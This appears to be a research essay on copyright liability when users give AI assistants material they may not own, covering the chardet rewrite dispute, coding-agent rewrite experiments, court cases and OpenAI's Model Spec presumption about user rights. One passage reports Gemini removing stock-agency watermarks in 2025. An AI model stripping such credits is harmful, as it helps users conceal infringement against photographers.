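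The two men were partly arguing about different things. In US law, exposure to a work helps to prove that someone copied it, but the owner must also show that the new work contains protected expression from the old one. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the GPL and the LGPL, saw no basis for concluding that version 7.0.0 had to be under the LGPL, because nobody had identified protected expression from earlier versions in it. Willison quotes his comment, and Heather Meeker's *The Chardet Controversy* says this analysis of the copyright question is probably right.

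A low similarity score doesn't settle that question in Blanchard's favour, though. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, would also score low, but most people would still say it derived from the original.

As of June 2026, these arguments about chardet had not reached court, and whether version 7.0 was a derivative work remained unresolved, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The paper adds that most maintainers could not afford to sue a large company over such a rewrite, so the absence of lawsuits is weak evidence of who is right.

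#### Testing the similarity score

Moumoula and colleagues tested how much a low JPlag score can prove. Their setup is closer to the pasted source file than to chardet, because the coding agents had the original in their workspace throughout. The agents produced 69 rewrites of six copyleft Python projects, repairing each until it passed a fixed set of behavioural tests, with no human editing the code.

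Fifteen of these came from one project, which five agents each rewrote under three prompts. All fifteen eventually passed the tests, and the first draft took a median of 18 minutes. Median similarity to the original was 64% with the prompt to keep the file layout and 22% with the prompt to use a new architecture. Only three of the five agents followed this pattern, however.

The researchers then gave three agents the new-architecture prompt and ran each agent three times on each of the six projects. Of these 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% similarity, and 34 of those also passed the tests. Six scored below 5%. All the agents had full access to the original, so a low score can't show that a rewriter never saw it.

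The scores were also unstable. Differences between repeated runs of the same project, agent and prompt accounted for 61% of the variation, compared with 14% for the choice of project and less than 1% for the choice of agent. In 7 of the 18 combinations, three identical runs produced scores both above and below the 25% line. A programmer who disliked the first score could run the agent again and publish a lower one.

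The researchers looked for better evidence of copying in the details that rewrites kept, but neither of the two measures they tried separated copies from independent work better than chance. On average, the rewrites retained 54% of the original's external imports (the outside libraries it calls on) and 48% of a set of distinctive facts such as strings and configuration values. Those figures were far higher than for unrelated projects, but independent programs that the researchers wrote for the same tasks often had as much in common with the original.

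The experiment's tests exercised only 20% to 58% of the lines in the original projects, so a rewrite that passed could still behave differently where it wasn't tested. The sample was also small, at six popular Python projects. The experiment did not address the legal question. Low similarity is poor evidence about access, but it may still be relevant to whether protected expression has survived.

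An assistant would have difficulty recognising this purpose from the prompts, because none of them mentioned escaping a licence and programmers often ask for new architectures for ordinary technical reasons. The assistant can do the work, keep the notice and say that the old licence may still apply. If the user says they want the code in order to evade the original terms, the assistant has a reason to reconsider.

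### Removing watermarks and notices

Deleting a copyright notice can be unlawful in its own right. Section 1202 of the US Copyright Act covers "copyright management information", which includes the author's name, the owner's name and the terms of use. It prohibits people from intentionally removing this information without authority if they know, or in a civil case have reasonable grounds to know, that doing so will induce, enable, facilitate or conceal infringement. A licence header or a photographer's credit can therefore fall under the section. The EU and the UK have similar rules for electronic rights information.

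In March 2025 Google gave developers access to experimental image editing in its Gemini 2.0 Flash model (Kampf and Brichtova, 2025, *Experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash native image generation*). Within days people were using it to remove watermarks. PetaPixel's *Google’s New AI-Powered Editing Photo Tool Will Remove Watermarks* (2025) describes it as good at removing even the complex watermarks of the picture agencies Getty Images and Shutterstock. According to Android Authority's *Gemini's image generator seems to excel at removing watermarks* (2025), the model also tried to fill in the gaps that the watermark left. It then added SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated images, which shows that AI was involved but does not restore the photographer's name.

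Digital Camera World's *AI could be stealing your photos in more ways than one* reports that models from two other developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, refused such requests. Claude's refusal is less informative than OpenAI's because Claude doesn't edit images anyway.

Google may have changed its policy quickly. Android Central's *Looks like Gemini Flash 2.0 lets you remove watermarks from pictures* (2025) quotes a user who tried the same thing on 17 March and was refused. One person's attempt is weak evidence of a new policy, especially as PetaPixel still described the tool as highly adept at the task two days later. These reports also concern an experimental model from early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what Google's image editors do now.

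Android Central describes removing a watermark without consent as illegal, but section 1202 is narrower because it also requires the person to know of the link to infringement. Photographers may remove the marks from their own proofs. But agencies supply clean files to customers who pay, so a user who asks an assistant to remove a Getty watermark has probably not paid for the picture. Few other requests reveal as much about the user's authority or are as easy for an assistant to recognise. Presuming that the user has rights to the picture is hard to defend here unless they offer a good explanation.

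### When users put in their own work

Users who own the text or images they give an AI assistant may not own everything it produces from them. In *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office said that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements. This can include output in which a human-authored work remains perceptible.

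The Office distinguished between prompts and what it called expressive inputs. A prompt such as "draw a cat in a robe" leaves most creative choices to the system, and the Office concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors of the result. An expressive input is the user's own work, such as a drawing or story. If the user's expression is perceptible in the output, the user is the author of at least that part, but the copyright doesn't cover what the system added.

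Two applications show the limits of what the Office would register. An artist drew a masked face with roses, gave the drawing to an AI system and asked for a photorealistic version. The outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems and leaves were still visible in the result, so the Office registered the picture, but only for those visible parts of the human drawing. In another case, an applicant supplied a photograph and asked an AI program to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office's Review Board upheld a refusal to register the result because the applicant had exerted too little creative control over it.

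A writer who has the unsigned essay proofread therefore keeps the copyright in their own sentences, but may own much less of the new version if the assistant replaces most of them. The same uncertainty affected chardet. According to Meeker, Blanchard later moved it from the MIT licence to 0BSD, a permissive licence that doesn't require anyone to keep a notice, to deflect the question of whether AI-generated code can have copyright.

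The Office's view matters when people register works, but courts can disagree, and other countries apply their own laws. The Office was also writing about people who give an AI system their own work. If the essay belongs to a stranger, then by the same reasoning the recognisable sentences in the output probably still belong to the stranger, however much the assistant has polished the rest.

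## Who is legally answerable when the user had no right to the material

If a user has an AI assistant rework a stranger's essay and the result infringes copyright, the stranger could bring a claim against the user, the provider or both. The claim against the user is fairly simple. The user chose the text and asked for the new version, and honestly believing that they had the right to do so is generally no defence. The provider's liability is harder to determine, and its contract with the user settles only part of the question.

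### What users promise in the terms of service

People who use ChatGPT on a consumer plan promise OpenAI that they have "all rights, licenses, and permissions needed" to provide their input. They also accept responsibility for the input and output, including for ensuring that both are lawful. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same warranty, as do its *Business Terms* for companies. Under the June 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, the customer is responsible for all input and its staff may provide it, so a firm answers to OpenAI for whatever its employees paste.

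The provider's rights to use the material vary more. OpenAI's business terms allow it to use a customer's content only to provide the service, comply with the law and enforce its policies, not to improve its products. Its consumer terms have also allowed it to use conversations to develop its models unless the user opts out.

In their 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI also had users warrant that they held the necessary rights, while Google told users to make sure that they did. Google and Microsoft took worldwide, royalty-free licences to users' material for purposes such as running and improving their services, and xAI's licence was also perpetual and irrevocable.

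Some contracts add an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from a legal claim. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to protect business customers against copyright claims over AI output. Microsoft and OpenAI excluded output made from input that the customer had no right to use, so a company whose employee pasted in a competitor's manual would not be protected. OpenAI's 2024 consumer terms also required businesses, but not individuals, to indemnify OpenAI.

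### What a warranty can and cannot do

A warranty determines which party to the contract bears a loss. Suppose a photographer wins $10,000 from a provider over a picture that a user uploaded without permission. The provider can then claim against the user for breach of the warranty, and if a court agrees that the breach caused the loss, the user owes the provider $10,000. If the user has no money, or the provider can't find them, the provider bears the loss.

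None of this affects the photographer, who never agreed to the terms and can still collect from the provider. The user also cannot license the photographer's rights to the provider. OpenAI's consumer terms let users keep their ownership of the input "as between you and OpenAI", which does not determine whether a third party owns it.

The warranty is also poor evidence of a user's rights, since honest and dishonest users accept the same clause. A user can keep the promise without owning any rights in the material, because the promise covers only the permissions the user needs. For example, a student who may lawfully paste in a textbook chapter under a copyright exception hasn't broken the promise, because the student doesn't need a licence.

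### Direct and secondary liability

Any liability the provider has to the photographer comes from copyright law, not from the contract. A direct infringer copies, adapts or distributes the work. A secondary infringer is legally responsible for someone else's infringement.

In the United States, a person can directly infringe copyright without knowing it. A printer who prints a pirated novel in good faith still infringes, though good faith can reduce the damages. This rule would be harsh on anyone who runs an automatic system, so courts generally also require volitional conduct. The defendant must have done something that counts as making the copy, beyond owning the machine that made it.

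The requirement goes back to *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), in which a federal court in California declined to hold an internet access provider directly liable for copies that its computers made automatically when a user posted Scientology texts. In 2008 a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to a remote video recorder run by the cable company Cablevision. Cablevision owned the equipment and supplied the programmes, but the court held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording.

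An AI provider could argue that its users are like the person who presses the button on a video recorder, because they choose the essay and the task, and the model responds automatically. This comparison works well when a user wants the plain text of a scanned article, because the model returns the words it received. It works less well for a rewrite, because the model produces every new sentence and the provider trained it to do that, whereas a video recorder doesn't choose any words. The provider could reply that the infringing part of the rewrite is whatever survives from the original, which came from the user. US courts have not settled how the requirement applies to this kind of request.

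Secondary liability has two main forms. Vicarious liability applies to a party that has the right and ability to supervise the infringer and a direct financial interest in the infringement, even if that party doesn't know about the infringement. Contributory liability applies to a party that encourages or assists the infringement. Before 2026, many US courts imposed it on defendants who knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it.

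### Cox v. Sony

On 25 March 2026, the US Supreme Court made contributory liability much harder to prove in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet service provider, over its subscribers' music piracy. According to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), a monitoring company had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices over roughly two years, each identifying a subscriber's internet address. The record companies won a $1 billion verdict. According to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, an appeals court then rejected the finding of vicarious liability and ordered a new calculation of damages. That left contributory liability for the Supreme Court to decide.

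The Court held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a plaintiff can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. Cox had done neither, and continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing was not enough to make it liable.

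All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, disagreed about why and would have kept other forms of secondary liability, including the material contribution test, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

Every provider must know that some users upload other people's work. Under the decision, that general knowledge doesn't make a provider contributorily liable in the US. By the majority's reasoning, a provider also wouldn't become liable by continuing to serve a particular user after receiving a complaint about them. A general-purpose assistant has many lawful uses, so a rights holder would struggle to show that the provider had tailored it to infringement. A company that advertised an app for removing picture agencies' watermarks would be in a much weaker position.

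*Cox* may protect AI providers less than it protects internet service providers. Cox carried data between its subscribers and other people's computers. An assistant produces the translation or the restyled photograph itself, so a rights holder can allege direct infringement, which doesn't require proof of intent. The Supreme Court didn't decide that kind of claim, and its ruling on contributory liability doesn't abolish vicarious liability.

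### Whether the hosting safe harbour fits

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act gives online services several safe harbours, which protect them from damages if they meet certain conditions. The hosting safe harbour covers infringement that occurs "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user". A host that learns of infringing material, or of facts that make the infringement apparent, must remove the material promptly. It must also act on proper notices from rights holders, have a policy for terminating repeat infringers, and not profit directly from infringing activity that it can control. It doesn't have to monitor its service for infringement.

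A provider has a reasonable case that the safe harbour covers the file a user uploads, since the user put it in the account. The case for covering the new version the assistant produces relies on decisions about video sites. Veoh and YouTube automatically converted uploaded videos into formats that other people could play, and federal appeals courts held, in 2013 for Veoh and 2012 for YouTube, that this processing did not take them outside the safe harbour. The provider could argue that if a host may convert a video, an assistant may turn a scanned page into text or put a directory into columns. It could also point out that the user asked for both the processing and the result.

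Rights holders can answer that those sites changed only the format of what users uploaded, whereas an assistant that translates a story produces new material. If the translation infringes, it does so as soon as it is made, even if the provider deletes both texts a second later. The system of notices also works badly here because the author of a pasted story can't see a private conversation, while a record company can find a pirated song on a public site and ask for its removal.

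Safe-harbour protection probably weakens as the assistant changes more of the material. Reformatting resembles the video cases, while a restyled photograph or a new chapter looks much more like something the service made. This is a prediction from older cases about different technology. A provider that lost the safe harbour would not automatically be liable, because the rights holder would still have to prove direct or secondary infringement.

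Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act provides a comparable exemption for hosts. It didn't protect the music generator Suno from a judgment in Munich in July 2026, in a case where the claimant had pasted song lyrics into the service.

### Lyrics on request and lyrics the user pasted in

The Munich judges had already considered a simpler case. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. It had obtained the lyrics with questions as short as "What is the chorus of the song", followed by the title, according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich In The GEMA*. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for any output they requested, because its models respond to prompts (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025).

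The court rejected this on 11 November 2025. According to an editorial headnote to the judgment, LG München I (2025), the operators of a language model are liable for infringing output because they control the act of infringement. They can lose that control to a user who provokes the output, but a simple prompt doesn't count as provocation.

The judgment isn't final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* listed the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court in May 2026. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), OpenAI maintains that the court misunderstood how its models work, arguing that they learn statistical relationships and don't store copies of their training data.

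In the Suno case, GEMA entered each song's complete original lyrics, its title and a musical style, but gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. The court could recognise the original music in the recordings Suno returned. According to the court's press release, reproduced in DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*, Suno argued that the results came from complex prompts which GEMA had refined repeatedly, so a deliberate act by the user had broken the chain of responsibility. The judges called the prompts simple and open-ended, and held Suno responsible for the music because it had chosen the training data, trained the models and run them. That judgment isn't final either.

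The court described GEMA's prompts as simple even though they contained whole lyrics, so the length of the pasted material can't be the deciding factor. The dispute was about the music, not infringement through the lyrics, and the judges looked at where the disputed expression came from.

The same approach gives a different answer when someone pastes lyrics into an assistant and asks it to correct the punctuation. The words in the output come from the user, and the model could return them even if its training data had contained no songs. If the lyricist complained about the corrected copy, the provider could argue with some force that the user determined its content. If a user instead types only the title and asks for the words, the resulting page may be identical, but the provider's model supplied the lyrics.

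| What the user does | Source of the disputed expression | Who is responsible on the Munich court's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the lyrics by title | Model | Provider (held in *GEMA v OpenAI*, under appeal) |
| Pastes the lyrics and asks for a song | Model, for the music | Provider, for the music (held in *GEMA v Suno*, not final) |
| Pastes the lyrics and asks for corrections | User | Probably the user (not decided) |
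| Pastes one verse and asks for the rest | Model, for the rest | Probably the provider, for the rest (not decided) |

A translation of the pasted lyrics would be harder to classify. The story and images come from the user's text, but the model chooses the new words. The two judgments give no clear answer, and a court might hold both the user and the provider responsible.

### Like Company v Google

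In a case now before the EU's Court of Justice, the user supplied even less than a title and a verse. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over answers from its chatbot Gemini. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026) reports that the prompt asked for a summary of one named article. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice, among other questions, whether the provider reproduces a publication when a user's prompt matches or refers to its text and the chatbot displays some or all of the content.

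Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) explains his test. A chatbot's answer can infringe a press publisher's rights if it copies an article and keeps its form of expression recognisable, to the point where the user no longer needs to read the original. Copying only the facts doesn't infringe, but paraphrasing doesn't automatically avoid infringement.

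Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such infringement is inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken adequate measures to prevent it. Occasional accidental infringements wouldn't be enough on their own. He thought Google had probably not infringed, since the answer didn't seem to retain the article's expression and Google appeared to have suitable safeguards, but he left it to the Hungarian court to establish the facts.

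The adviser's opinion isn't binding. The Court follows most of its advisers' opinions, according to Landauro and Foo (2026) in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*. They expected a ruling within months. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation in late November.

The case concerns articles that the chatbot retrieves from the web, and some of the reasoning doesn't apply well to pasted text. Szpunar gave weight to whether the chatbot had bypassed a paywall, and the provider bypasses nothing when a subscriber pastes a newspaper article into the conversation. But a long summary could replace the original just as well whether the user or the chatbot supplied the article. If the Court adopts his approach to responsibility, publishers could argue that a provider needs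 safeguards for pasted articles too.

### Does knowledge create liability?

One explanation for this presumption is that providers don't want to learn that a user lacks rights to the material. On this view, if an assistant asked who owned an essay and learned that the user had stolen it, the provider would then be liable for helping.

Several legal rules give this some support. A host can lose the protection of section 512 if it learns about infringing material and leaves it in place, and Article 6 of the Digital Services Act works similarly. Knowledge is also an element of the US offence of removing copyright information, such as a photographer's credit. It can also increase damages. For a work registered in time, US courts can award statutory damages of $750 to $30,000, but up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful and as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know the use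 was infringing. Before *Cox*, knowledge and a material contribution could also be enough for contributory liability.

But ignorance protects a provider less than the explanation implies. Direct and vicarious infringement don't require knowledge, so a provider could be liable for a rewrite even if it didn't suspect that the original was somebody else's. US courts also treat wilful blindness (deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one strongly suspects) as knowledge. Szpunar's approach would give providers a reason to take precautions, because those without them would be more exposed to liability. Since *Cox*, knowledge also matters less in US contributory infringement law, where it used to matter most.

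It is also unclear when a provider knows what its model has processed. If a programmer pastes in a file whose licence header names somebody else, the model processes that name, but probably no employee sees it. Courts developed their rules about knowledge for people and for companies that act through people. A rights holder could argue that a company which builds a system to read documents should be treated as knowing what those documents contain. The provider could reply that it would then be treated as knowing the contents of millions of private conversations a day, even though section 512 doesn't require hosts to monitor anything.

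The claim that providers adopted the presumption to stay ignorant is conjecture. The warranties are compatible with that motive, but ordinary websites used such clauses long before AI assistants existed. And when OpenAI's models refused to remove watermarks from photographs in 2025, the company was acting on a sign that the picture belonged to someone else, which would be unlikely if it wanted to stay ignorant.

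## Why developers tell assistants to presume the user's rights

OpenAI has published the most explicit instruction to presume the user's rights. In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to assume that the user "has the rights and permissions to provide the content". The instruction applies when someone pastes in or uploads material and asks the assistant to transform or analyse it, for example by translating, paraphrasing, summarising or formatting it, or by improving its grammar.

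The wording covers the user's right to give a text to the assistant, but not a right to publish the assistant's output. For example, OpenAI doesn't tell the assistant to presume that a subscriber who pastes in a newspaper article may publish a full translation of it. But it also doesn't tell the assistant to treat a request for a translation differently from a request for a summary, so an assistant that follows the instruction will probably provide both.

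### An exception to the rules on content

OpenAI put the presumption in an exception to its rules on what the assistant may produce. Under those rules, the assistant must never produce prohibited content, which consists only of sexual content involving minors. It must not normally produce restricted content, such as detailed instructions for dangerous activities or sensitive personal data. It may produce sensitive content, such as erotica or gore, only in suitable contexts, including medical and historical ones.

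A translated or enciphered version counts as the same content, so without an exception the assistant might have to refuse to sort a user's list of home addresses by street. The exception lets it transform restricted and sensitive material that the user has supplied.

An unsigned essay about the French Revolution isn't obviously restricted or sensitive, but it might belong to a stranger. An assistant could then refuse to work on it because another rule requires the assistant to respect creators and their intellectual property rights. Presuming that the user has the necessary rights removes this reason to refuse.

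The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) contained the presumption in the same words, but with a much broader exception.

| | May 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Never refuse" to transform or analyse supplied content | Comply with "limited requests" to do so |
| Rules it overrides | All the rules stated before it, including those on creators' rights, privacy and obeying the law | Only the rules on restricted and sensitive content |
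| What the assistant may add | No significant new information | No new disallowed content, missing parts or refinements of dangerous details |
| Material the user names by link or title | Not covered | Not covered |

In 2024 OpenAI's only stated reason for the presumption was that its terms of use prohibit people from violating others' rights. The 2025 version repeats this reason and adds a fuller defence of the exception. OpenAI may have had the additional arguments in mind from the start, but it published them after adopting the rule.

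OpenAI has revised the Spec at least three times since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the revisions of December 2025 and August 2026 mainly concerned teenage users, false premises and how the model describes its own abilities. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest revision on 29 October 2026, which reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. None of the company's release notes on these three revisions mentions the transformation exception, so the presumption has probably survived. But the October note, which appears in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), also refers to unspecified changes in some default behaviours, so the wording may be different now.

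In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice, but one change he noticed could affect the material users supply. In explaining the purpose of its highest-level rules, OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing models from exposing private information or breaking the law. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new text. A user has told ChatGPT that his friend Leo recently stopped drinking, and ChatGPT should write a birthday invitation without mentioning it. OpenAI can therefore presume that a user has the right to share a fact with the assistant without presuming that the assistant may pass it on.

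### Testing OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI's main argument is that the user already has the material, so transforming it adds very little risk. In the threshold formula, the assistant's share of the harm is then close to zero. The argument works well when the harm comes from knowing what the material contains. If a user has a recipe for an illegal drug and can read it, the assistant reveals nothing new by putting it into a table.

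Copyright harm often comes from what people do with the version the assistant produces. Suppose a user pastes in a Korean short story, asks for an English translation and posts it online. The user already had the story, but the English readers who might have bought an authorised translation did not. Or suppose a student finds a stranger's essay and asks for a paraphrase to hand in. The teacher's plagiarism checker might have matched the original essay to a copy, but it is much less likely to match the paraphrase. In both examples the output is more usable than the input, so the fact that the user already had the original is a poor guide to how much harm the assistant adds.

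OpenAI accepts this point for dangerous material. The assistant may translate or format harmful instructions that the user supplies, but it must not refine the dangerous details or correct the instructions, since that would make them work better. OpenAI sets no comparable limit on helping someone make an infringing copy easier to sell or harder to recognise.

In other cases, the harm is done before the assistant answers. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications, because of the risk to confidentiality. A reviewer has proper access to an application but no right to paste it into a chatbot. This weakens OpenAI's premise about access more than its conclusion, because refusing to summarise the application wouldn't undo the disclosure.

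OpenAI also argues that other tools can do the same work without advanced AI. This is largely true of the tasks it mentions, which are encoding, formatting, spell-checking and translation, since word processors and translation websites have long offered them. But OpenAI also permits paraphrasing and summarising, which it doesn't list among the things other tools can do. Older software could replace words with synonyms, but it was poor at rewriting a ten-page article in a consistent new style. The argument is therefore weakest for paraphrasing, where the assistant can also do most to disguise the source. Even for translation, the fact that another tool exists doesn't show that a user would have bothered to use it.

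The existence of legitimate uses supports the presumption that users have authority over their material. OpenAI's examples are content moderation and annotation, in which people sort and label material that others have written. A moderator who asks whether a post is a threat doesn't need to own the post. But these examples don't show how common legitimate uses are among people who want a text paraphrased. Many of those people may be honest, but a large minority could still be dishonest.

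The argument from the terms of use is the only one that OpenAI ties directly to the presumption, but accepting the terms is weak evidence that a user has the rights, because dishonest users accept them too. OpenAI's terms also forbid using its services to hurt others, yet the company doesn't tell its assistant to presume that someone who asks how to build a bomb has a lawful purpose and to explain the steps. The presumption about rights is acceptable only if being wrong usually does little harm, and the other arguments are needed to establish that.

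The terms make more sense as a way to assign blame. Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI discusses a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods and could misuse the answer. It calls such misuse "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior", for which it may act against the user's account. By the same reasoning, a user who lies about an essay, or says nothing about it, is responsible for the result. That is fair between OpenAI and the user, but it doesn't protect the essay's author.

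OpenAI adds that the model will often lack the context to tell whether the user has the rights, which is true of most pasted text. But a presumption should end when there is enough evidence against it, such as a user saying that the owner refused permission. OpenAI does not include this condition in its presumption about rights, although it includes one when it tells the assistant to assume that users have a weak preference for kindness and truth "unless given evidence to the contrary".

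A model without enough context could also tell the user what it is assuming. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the October 2026 version in which the model compares job offers for a user. It may rely on priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows that it has done so and lets the user correct it. OpenAI's 2025 exception doesn't include a similar requirement for assumptions about rights. If a user plans to publish a translation, the model could easily add a sentence noting that the author's permission may be necessary.

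OpenAI's last argument is that it can deal with misuse outside the model, for example by blocking specific requests, monitoring for unusual activity and responding to reports of unauthorised content. A company can see patterns that don't show up in a single conversation. If one account pastes in four hundred consecutive chapters from different novels and asks for paraphrases, a monitoring system could detect this even though each request looks ordinary. Reports are less useful, because an author can complain only if the new version appears somewhere. OpenAI writes that it "may" take these precautions, so the Spec doesn't guarantee that any of them applies to a given kind of material.

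These arguments support some transformations more than others. All of them apply when a user wants the spelling corrected in a document for private use. They are weaker when a user wants to publish a paraphrase of a whole article, because the paraphrase may do harm that the original could not, and simpler tools may not be able to produce it. OpenAI nevertheless wrote the same presumption for both.

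### Where the exception stops

The exception covers only material that the user includes directly, in a message or a file. A link or a book title doesn't count, so the assistant may not use one to fetch disallowed content. It also may not invent or infer missing parts of the material, such as the remaining verses of a song.

Prohibited content stays prohibited even when the user supplies it, so the assistant must refuse to translate or summarise a sexual story about a child. The exception also makes no allowance for good causes. A researcher can ask the assistant to classify restricted material but can't use the research to justify asking for new examples of it. The exception covers only information, not actions, so the assistant may translate an instruction to delete a company's records, but that doesn't permit it to delete them.

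How an assistant should handle song lyrics depends heavily on who supplies them. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the lyrics of a copyrighted song by title, and the assistant should decline to provide them in full and offer to discuss the song's themes. If the user pastes the same lyrics and asks the assistant to add line breaks and punctuation, the exception appears to allow it.

OpenAI's distinction between requested and pasted lyrics depends on whether the user already has the words, and copyright law doesn't treat possession as authority. The person who asks for a song by title may have written it and lost the file, and the person who pastes the words may have copied them from a pirate website. The distinction is still reasonable, because OpenAI's concern is what the assistant adds. A model that recites lyrics on request can supply them to millions of people who don't have them, while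 a model that punctuates pasted lyrics returns them to somebody who does. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's other example, in which a user links to a news article and the assistant declines to get round the paywall. A user who pastes the article has already got past the paywall or found a copy elsewhere.

#### Does it reach the rule on creators' rights?

OpenAI states that the exception overrides only its policies on restricted and sensitive content. The heading "Respect creators and their rights" comes after the heading for restricted content and before the one for sensitive content, so the creators' rule appears to belong to the restricted class. But OpenAI names information hazards and sensitive personal data as examples of restricted content and doesn't mention copyrighted works. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the creators' rule as a separate entry. This is weak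 evidence that the exception doesn't cover the rule, because he also lists the privacy rule separately, even though OpenAI gives sensitive personal data as an example of restricted content.

The first draft was clearer because its exception applied "notwithstanding the rules stated above", which included the creators' rule. It would also be odd to put a presumption about rights in an exception that had nothing to do with rights. The exception therefore probably applies to the creators' rule, though OpenAI could have said so explicitly.

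Whether the exception covers the creators' rule makes no difference for an unsigned essay, since an assistant that presumes the user has the rights sees no infringement. It matters if a user pastes in a story and says that the author has refused permission for a translation. If the exception covers the creators' rule, that rule gives the assistant no reason to decline. If it doesn't, the assistant has two conflicting highest-level rules, one to transform supplied material and one to respect the author's rights. OpenAI instructs the assistant to default to inaction in such conflicts, so it should decline. It might have to decline either way, because the 2025 exception leaves in place the rule about operating within the law.

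The Spec contains no example that settles this. The exception has two examples, a request to translate a question about cannabis into German and a request to convert an alumni directory into a spreadsheet. The right response to both is to comply. The examples under the creators' rule concern a song title and a link. None of these examples involves a copyrighted work that the user has pasted in.

Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of the 2026 version. He argues that in many of its new examples, several considerations already determine the answer, so neither a model nor a reader can learn from them what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. His criticism also fits the transformation exception well, though he wasn't writing about it.

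OpenAI can reply that the public Spec may not include every detail of its policies. It also argues for broad defaults on the grounds that a model would behave less predictably if it had to derive every answer from general principles. This is a good defence of a simple rule for unsigned essays, because a model that tried to guess each user's history would make many arbitrary refusals. It is a weaker defence of leaving out users who admit that they lack permission, since including one example of such a user would make the model's behaviour more predictable.

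### What other developers publish

Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to care about creators' rights and not to help infringe them, while recognising that most engagement with existing works, including analysis, brief quotation and parody, can be legitimate. It doesn't give Claude a general instruction to presume that users have rights over what they paste.

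Claude could still arrive at a presumption by imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them, as Anthropic recommends. Under this method, some tasks are worth doing even if most of the people who ask have bad intentions, because the possible harm is low, while others are too dangerous even if only one in a million would misuse the answer. The method favors proofreading an unsigned essay, as OpenAI's rule does, but it leaves more room to refuse a paraphrase that a user wants in order to get past a plagiarism checker. It is also less predictable, since two readers of the constitution could disagree about who sends a given message.

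The companies' usage policies are much more alike. Anthropic's September 2025 policy prohibits people from infringing a third party's intellectual property or sharing personal information without consent. Google's December 2024 prohibited use policy for generative AI bans violating other people's privacy and intellectual property rights. Microsoft's terms for Copilot and xAI's acceptable use policy contain similar bans.

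A usage policy sets rules for users. It prohibits the salesman with his former employer's client list from infringing anyone's rights, but it doesn't determine what the assistant should do when he pastes the list without explanation. In 2025 xAI also published some of its instructions for its model Grok, including one to refuse users who are clearly trying to commit crimes. Someone who pastes an unsigned essay isn't clearly doing that, so the instruction would seldom lead to a refusal. Google and Microsoft may privately give their models more specific guidance.

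These documents don't show that OpenAI's assistant is the most trusting. OpenAI has written down a presumption that other companies may have trained into their models without announcing it, and its own models may not always follow the text. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company acknowledged in October 2026 that its current models did not yet fully reflect the Spec.

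### Commercial motives

OpenAI doesn't give a commercial reason for the presumption, but several are plausible. For example, a company whose assistant questioned people about their own essays might lose them to a competitor whose assistant didn't. OpenAI gives developers who build products on its models wide latitude partly because it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules on users to be "less competitive in an open market". It presumably knows that such rules would make ChatGPT less competitive too.

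Disputes over ownership would also be expensive. Asking about ownership in only 1% of the requests to edit or translate text that consumers sent ChatGPT in June 2025 would have meant about three million questions a day. Some users would have objected, and others would have sent contracts or emails as proof. OpenAI would have had to pay people to review these documents or use a model to do it, and either would sometimes have been wrong.

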